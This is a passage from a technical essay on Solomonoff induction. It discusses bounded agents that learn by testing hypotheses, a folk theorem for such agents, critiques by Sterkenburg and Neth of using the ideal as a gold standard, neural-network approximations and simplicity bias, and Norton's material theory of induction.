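2. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. The bet pays 0.5 on average, so the record of this hypothesis rises by about 0.01 per test. The agent's estimate must eventually stay at 0.49 or above, and the same argument works for 0.499 and so on.
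3. The agent's estimates therefore approach at least 0.5 in rounds where the sure payment is 0.3, and at least 0.6 in the others, for an average of 0.55. Since it can't overestimate, its rewards must average at least 0.55 too.

Always taking the sure payment earns 0.45 on average, and always betting earns 0.5. To average 0.55, the agent must bet when the sure payment is 0.3 and take the payment when it is 0.6, except in a fraction of cases that shrinks to zero. It can reject a hypothesis that overestimates the bet's earnings at 0.9, because each test lowers that hypothesis's record by about 0.4.

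The same reasoning resolves the paradoxical offer. One hypothesis recommends declining and promises 1/2, which declining always pays, so the agent must earn at least 1/2 on average. Accepting always pays nothing, so the agent learns to decline, and the share of rounds in which it accepts shrinks toward zero. It still has to test the hypothesis that recommends accepting and promises 1, but less and less often.

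Regret would be a poor standard here. An agent that always declines has a regret of 1/2 per round because the declined offer would have paid 1, though no agent could have collected that money. An agent can keep regret low by randomising its choices if the payoffs don't depend on how the random draws come out, but Oesterheld and colleagues object that minimising regret can mean earning less. In one of their examples, an agent chooses the first of two options with probability p. The first option pays 1/4 + p/2, and the second pays p/4 more. Always choosing the first earns 3/4 with a regret of 1/4, while always choosing the second earns 1/4 with no regret.

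A program can satisfy both conditions by running an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round. The allowances shrink over time but add up to infinity, so a hypothesis that has lost its wealth eventually gets another test. The auction needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses themselves.

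The allowances partly serve as a prior, because hypotheses earlier in the list receive more. In the paper's example, the hypothesis in place i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. Suppose the first hypothesis always bids 0.5 and earns it. The tenth can't win an auction until its allowances add up to more than 0.5, which takes about 10²¹ rounds, however good its advice is. Larger allowances would shorten the wait, but would also let the agent overestimate by more in the meantime.

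The theory also considers only the reward in the current round. In the lever example, one hypothesis recommends the right lever and predicts a reward of 1. This is always higher than the agent's estimate of 0.4, so the agent has to test the hypothesis. A dogmatic AIXI would never test it, and so would miss the generous environment. But in the trap, a single test ends all rewards, and the agent can then satisfy both conditions by estimating zero forever.

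### The folk theorem

When two of these agents play a game against each other, each can secure a certain payoff by always taking the same action, whatever the other does. In the prisoner's dilemma above, always defecting secures 0.25. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that each agent's long-run average payoff is at least this secured amount if its pool includes some very simple hypotheses. They also prove a converse, which they call a *folk theorem*. For any pattern of joint play that gives both agents more than they can secure alone, there are agents that meet both conditions and whose play comes as close to that pattern as we like.

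Two such agents can therefore cooperate almost all the time and earn about 0.75 each. In the folk theorems about repeated games, players cooperate because they fear later punishment, but these agents care only about the present round. Defecting against a cooperator earns 1, so a cooperating agent must have some other reason to reject a hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 0.9. In the proof, the agents coordinate their tests so that each tries defection only in rounds when the other also defects. Each test then earns 0.25, and the hypothesis's record falls by 0.65. This satisfies the second condition, which requires enough tests but not representative ones. Agents who coordinate can pick out unlucky rounds for their tests, whereas an agent betting on pi can't because it can't predict the digits.

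The same freedom allows much less appealing results. One agent could cooperate almost always while the other defects in 64 per cent of rounds. The first would earn about 0.27 and the second about 0.91, which the theorem allows because both figures are above 0.25. It also allows play very close to constant mutual defection. The two conditions don't favour any of these outcomes, so which one occurs depends on how the agents schedule their tests.

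## Can a reasoner with limited resources be guided by the ideal?

Nobody can compute the Solomonoff prior, but its advocates think people can still use it to judge the methods they can run. In a 1997 passage quoted by Neth, Solomonoff wrote that his theory "can serve as a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". In *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Hutter expected classical statisticians to eventually accept the prior as a gold standard. He thought it should take "a decade or so" to convince AI researchers and philosophers that the induction problem had a conceptual solution. Sixteen years later, philosophers still disagree about whether a limited reasoner can learn anything from the standard.

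### The case for an unreachable standard

Sterkenburg compares the gold standard with *ideal epistemology*, which the philosopher Jennifer Carr has defended. Ideal epistemologists look for norms of rationality that no one with a finite mind could fully obey, and treat them as an ideal that people can approximate. Approximation seems to have a clear meaning in Solomonoff's case. A forecaster can limit the length of the programs in the sum and the number of steps each one runs. As she raises these limits, her results approach the original prior.

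*A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (Yudkowsky, 2021, LessWrong version) makes a more modest claim through its character Blaine. He argues that if we can write a program that would solve a problem with unlimited computing power, we at least understand what the problem is. His example is chess. Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because each step in algebra follows necessarily from the one before, while a chess position allows many moves, and the fixed motion of gears could never select one. Shannon's search through every move and reply shows that a machine can examine many possible moves. Blaine admits that Solomonoff's theory gives no firm recipe for approximating the ideal.

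In a comment on the dialogue, a reader called gjm objects that Shannon never needed infinite computing power. The full tree of a chess game is finite, and Shannon also described a shallower search that a real machine could run. Even a machine that looked only a couple of moves ahead would beat some beginners, which is enough to refute Poe. Solomonoff's sum is infinite, and according to gjm, a finite version would either consider only programs too short to be useful or need more computing power than the observable universe could supply. In gjm's view, Solomonoff's theory completes only one of several stages between having no idea how to do something and having a practical algorithm, and each stage may take a comparable advance in understanding.

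Another reader, John Maxwell, points out that a practical method may not resemble the one we would use with unlimited computing power. A computer with unlimited power could sort a list by trying every possible order. A list of 20 numbers has about 2.4 quintillion orders, but practical methods sort it with fewer than 100 comparisons. Nobody would discover those methods by gradually cutting steps from the exhaustive search.

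Copying one feature of the ideal, such as its use of all the data, can even make a limited reasoner's forecasts worse. Ashley asks whether someone might do better by forgetting some of her data. Blaine answers that extra data never lowers the expected accuracy of a reasoner with unlimited computing power, but agrees that forgetting can make sense for anyone else. Suppose a forecaster has time to check a billion symbols of program output against her data. She can test a thousand programs on the last million symbols or a million programs on the last thousand. If the right program is hard to find but easy to recognise, she should test more programs and ignore most of her data.

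### Any method can count as an approximation

Sterkenburg distinguishes two uses of the gold standard. Some people use it to describe machine learning as gradually approaching the ideal, and others use it to advise researchers on what to do next.

His objection to the description is that any computable method approximates some Solomonoff prior. Even a perverse method will do. Suppose that after m ones and n zeros, the *contrary rule* gives another 1 the probability (n + 1)/(m + n + 2), so it expects a run to end more strongly the longer it lasts. We can build a universal machine around this rule:

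1. If the input begins with 0, the machine uses the rest of it as coin tosses and prints symbols with the probabilities that the contrary rule gives.
2. If the input begins with 1, the machine waits for a billion steps and then treats the rest as input to an ordinary universal machine.

The Solomonoff prior for this machine has all the usual guarantees. But a forecaster who stops the calculation before a billion steps gets output only from inputs that begin with 0, so her rescaled forecasts match the contrary rule's. After twenty 1s, she gives another 1 a probability of 1/22. The full prior gives a very different forecast. If a 30-bit program prints endless 1s on this machine, the odds in its favour over the contrary rule after those twenty 1s are about 95 billion to 1.

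Setting a higher limit would eventually help the forecaster with a fixed machine, but she has no way to know how high is high enough, and for any limit there is another machine that waits longer. The commenter gjm suggests also giving less weight to slow programs. The programs still running would then have little weight, so the forecaster could bound her error. But this replaces Solomonoff's ideal with a computable one, and Putnam's recipe produces a computable pattern that it can't learn.

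Sterkenburg relates his argument to Max Albert's 2001 claim that in Bayesian learning "anything goes". Even if someone seems to have learned badly, expecting a 0 after seeing 111, we can always credit her with a prior that favoured 1110 from the start. Albert's claim is less of a problem for a person deciding what to believe next, because she can't choose her prior after the fact. But it undermines the use of the theory to describe past research, because whatever researchers did, some choice of machine and limit would make it look like progress towards the ideal.

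Sterkenburg gives a separate, three-part objection to the advice to approximate the ideal. First, the advice doesn't specify which of the infinitely many Solomonoff priors to approximate. Second, whichever prior a researcher chooses, every approximation she can run loses universal reliability, the property that made the prior a standard. Third, the theory doesn't show which approximations are better than others in the short term. This leaves only the suggestion to include as many hypotheses as possible, and Sterkenburg questions whether all the mathematics was needed for that.

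Defenders would add that the reasoner should weight the hypotheses by simplicity. Sterkenburg replies that any predictor favours short descriptions in some code, so this advice excludes nothing until someone says which codes are legitimate. If the reasoner fixes an ordinary programming language before seeing the data, the advice excludes a great deal, including the contrary rule. But universal reliability gives her no reason to choose that language over the machine with the billion-step delay.

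### Neth's dilemma

Critics object that Solomonoff induction's forecasts depend on the reference machine, and defenders reply that different Solomonoff priors almost surely converge as data accumulate. To the objection that nobody can compute these priors, defenders reply that people can use computable approximations. Neth argues that the second reply undermines the first, because computable approximations may never converge.

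His argument treats an approximation as a computable measure. Putnam's recipe turns any such measure into a computable sequence to which the measure gives probability zero. A second approximation can give that same sequence a positive probability. Neth's example starts with the fair coin. If the recipe chooses 0 whenever the two symbols are equally likely, it produces endless 0s. The fair coin gives this infinite sequence probability zero, but a predictor certain of 0s gives it probability 1.

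A variation shows how the disagreement between two forecasters can grow. Carol treats the data as tosses of a fair coin. David gives half his weight to the fair coin and half to the hypothesis that every symbol is 0. Before any data arrive, David gives endless 0s a probability of 1/2 and Carol gives them zero. After ten 0s, David's probability has risen to 1,024/1,025 and Carol's is still zero. They have seen the same data and both follow Bayes' rule, but their disagreement has almost doubled. Neth cites a general theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one forecaster gives a positive probability to something to which another gives zero, she must also give a positive probability to their disagreement growing towards the maximum.

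A defender could allow only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero. These would converge, but they would all give probability zero to some of the same computable sequences. Neth objects that this assumes more about the world than that it is computable, and the Solomonoff prior was meant to avoid such assumptions.

Another possible reply is that the forecaster's real probabilities are those of the Solomonoff prior, and she uses the approximation only to calculate and report them. Neth grants that this would solve the problem if it were possible. But he finds it plausible that any physical agent can only represent and act on a computable prior, so it is unclear what would make the incomputable Solomonoff prior hers. She could also give up the claim to objectivity. Neth says his argument raises no new problem for subjective Bayesians, who never expected everyone to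 agree.

The dilemma shows that approximations aren't guaranteed to converge, not that they usually fail to. If two forecasters mix the same thousand computable measures with different positive weights, Bayesian consistency ensures that their predictions will almost surely converge on data generated by any of those measures. But they agree because they use the same measures, and they could do that without Solomonoff's theory.

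### Training networks on random programs

Some researchers have tried to approximate Solomonoff induction with neural networks, which are programs with many numbers that training adjusts to reduce the network's loss. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) generated random programs in a simple language with seven instructions. They ran each program for up to 1,000 steps and kept at most 256 symbols of output. They then trained networks, using log loss, to predict each symbol from the ones before it. With enough data and perfect training, a sufficiently flexible network would learn the forecasts of a Solomonoff prior with the same limits on running time and output length.

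They first tested the method on a simpler kind of random source, for which a known algorithm calculates the ideal mixture's forecasts exactly. On sequences of 256 symbols, a large Transformer, the type of network used in large language models, matched the ideal forecasts. It did poorly on sequences of 1,024 symbols, which were longer than any it was trained on. An older type of network called an LSTM did better on these.

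Nobody could calculate the ideal forecasts for the random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks with an upper limit on the ideal's loss, which they got by shortening the program that had generated each output. All the networks had losses below this limit, and larger networks had lower losses. But they call the limit rather loose, so the result doesn't show how close the networks came to the ideal. Transformers trained on random programs also became slightly more accurate on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

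These results show that networks can learn to predict like a mixture, but the training data determine which mixture. If the limit on running time were short enough, networks trained on programs from the machine with the billion-step delay would have learned the contrary rule. Grau-Moya and colleagues also changed the probabilities of the instructions, which increased the yield of interesting programs 137-fold. As with Sterkenburg's biased coin, the full prior stays universal after such a change, so universality can't be the reason for preferring the version with more interesting programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that text written by people suits human tasks better than their random programs do, and that they can't guarantee their networks are universal.

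Later work has looked at how close an approximation needs to be. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng suppose that a trained network's expected log loss exceeds the mixture's by only a small amount when the data come from the mixture itself. They prove that the network's average extra error across sources is then small too, if each source counts in proportion to its weight. On a particular source with a low weight, the extra error can still be enormous. (They used AI tools to develop and draft the proofs, and say that they checked them all.)

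Their proof method gives a simple example. Suppose the mixture assigns some opening stretch of a sequence a probability of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. We can change the network so that it outputs a probability of one half for each of the 1,048 symbols after that opening. When the opening occurs, each of these forecasts adds at most 1 bit to the expected loss, but the opening is so rare that the average loss rises by less than 0.001 bits. If a source always produces that opening and then continues in a regular way, the network gives 1,048 useless forecasts in a row.

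Li and Teng show that if the extra loss stays finite over an infinite run, the network's total error on every source in the mixture is finite. By Putnam's argument, no program can achieve that when the mixture contains all computable measures. For a network that can actually be run, the result therefore applies only to a fixed number of symbols or to a smaller mixture. Li and Teng recommend giving important but rare tasks a larger share of the training data. This is more specific than "include many hypotheses", but the researcher still has to decide which tasks are important.

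Researchers dispute whether ordinary language models also approximate Solomonoff induction. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* cites Wan and Mei's 2025 finding that Transformers improve more from further training on examples they had predicted badly than on those they had predicted well. This fits Bayes' rule, under which surprising data shift the weights on hypotheses most, but it is weak evidence for Solomonoff's theory in particular, since many learning methods correct large errors more than small ones. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that the issue is where a network's assumptions come from, and that in Grau-Moya and colleagues' experiment they came from the random programs. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) adds that the convergence theorem applies to the incomputable predictor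 and doesn't automatically extend to Transformers.

### A simplicity bias in neural networks

Other researchers have studied whether neural networks favour simple patterns before any training. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025), Mingard and colleagues study networks that learn Boolean functions. A Boolean function outputs 0 or 1 for each combination of binary inputs. With seven inputs there are 128 combinations, so we can write each function as a string of 128 bits, and there are 2¹²⁸ such functions.

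Mingard and colleagues set a network's adjustable numbers at random and record which function it computes. They repeat this many times to estimate how probable each function is before training, and treat these probabilities as the network's prior. They measure a function's complexity with a method based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens a string by replacing repeated blocks with references to earlier ones. They find that a function's probability falls roughly exponentially as its complexity rises. Sterkenburg reports that this pattern hardly depends on how they choose the random numbers, and that other measures of complexity gave similar results.

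They suggest that this bias helps explain why networks predict well on new data. Some bias is necessary, since the no-free-lunch theorems imply that under a uniform prior over these functions, training data would give no information about new inputs. Mingard and colleagues prove that the prior becomes uniform in an extreme setting they call the fully chaotic limit. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) summarises the rest of the explanation, which is that real data tend to have simple descriptions, so a network that favours simple functions is more likely to find one close to the truth.

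Mingard and colleagues also see a "qualitative similarity" to Solomonoff induction, since in both cases every hypothesis is possible and simpler ones are exponentially more probable. They propose looking for further insight in formal arguments about the optimality of Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg considers the experimental finding interesting and possibly significant, but doubts that the comparison is useful or even meaningful. The networks' prior resembles the distribution associated with one popular type of compression. Calling it a stand-in for the universal prior suggests that it shares that prior's guarantees, which no computable method can have.

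Lempel-Ziv complexity and Kolmogorov complexity can also differ greatly. For example, the outputs of a Boolean function of 20 inputs could be the first million or so binary digits of π. A short program can print these digits, so their Kolmogorov complexity is low. But they contain no repetition that Lempel-Ziv compression can use, so their Lempel-Ziv complexity is close to that of a random string. A prior based on Lempel-Ziv complexity would give this function almost no weight.

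Sterkenburg's objection does not undermine the proposed explanation, which requires only that networks are biased towards certain functions and that real data often resemble those functions. Researchers can test both claims without referring to a universal prior. He recommends asking which kinds of data suit this bias and which do not. Solomonoff's theory may have helped researchers think of measuring complexity, and he accepts that it could motivate people in this way. But how they found the idea gives no further reason to trust the networks' predictions.

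### Norton's local facts

Which data suit which bias also matters for John Norton's material theory, according to which induction has no universal rules. In a 2003 paper, Norton compares two inferences: "Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples do" and "Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples do." They have the same form, but only the first is any good, because bismuth is an element and samples of an element generally have the same melting point. "Wax" is a name for many different mixtures. Norton argues that no general rule is needed or available beyond facts like these, a view he sums up as "all induction is local."

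Suppose we test ten samples of bismuth and ten of wax, and write a 1 for every sample that melts at the expected temperature. If they all do, both records are 1111111111, so any predictor given only this string must make the same forecast for bismuth as for wax. Solomonoff's defenders can answer that the string leaves out most of the evidence. In the Arbital dialogue, Blaine insists on including everything a person has seen or heard, which would include that person's chemistry lessons. A Solomonoff mixture given that history could learn that elements are more uniform than waxes.

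Norton and the defenders can therefore agree about bismuth and the importance of background facts, but they disagree about what justifies believing those facts. A defender says that people learned about elements from earlier observations, so they must have relied on some general way of learning. Norton says that other local facts justified that inference, and others justified those. Critics object that this chain either never ends or goes in a circle. Norton accepts that the facts support one another and compares them to the stones of an arch, none of which would stay up alone. This seems a fair description of mature sciences, but it is harder to see how it applies to a reasoner who starts with no established facts.

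Norton's theory has the advantage that someone with limited time can act on it. She can find out whether a substance is an element without running any programs. But if the ten samples come from a substance nobody has identified, the only guidance she gets from the theory is to investigate further. A mixture of a few computable predictors would give her a forecast for the eleventh sample immediately, but she would have to choose the predictors and their weights without knowing what the substance is.
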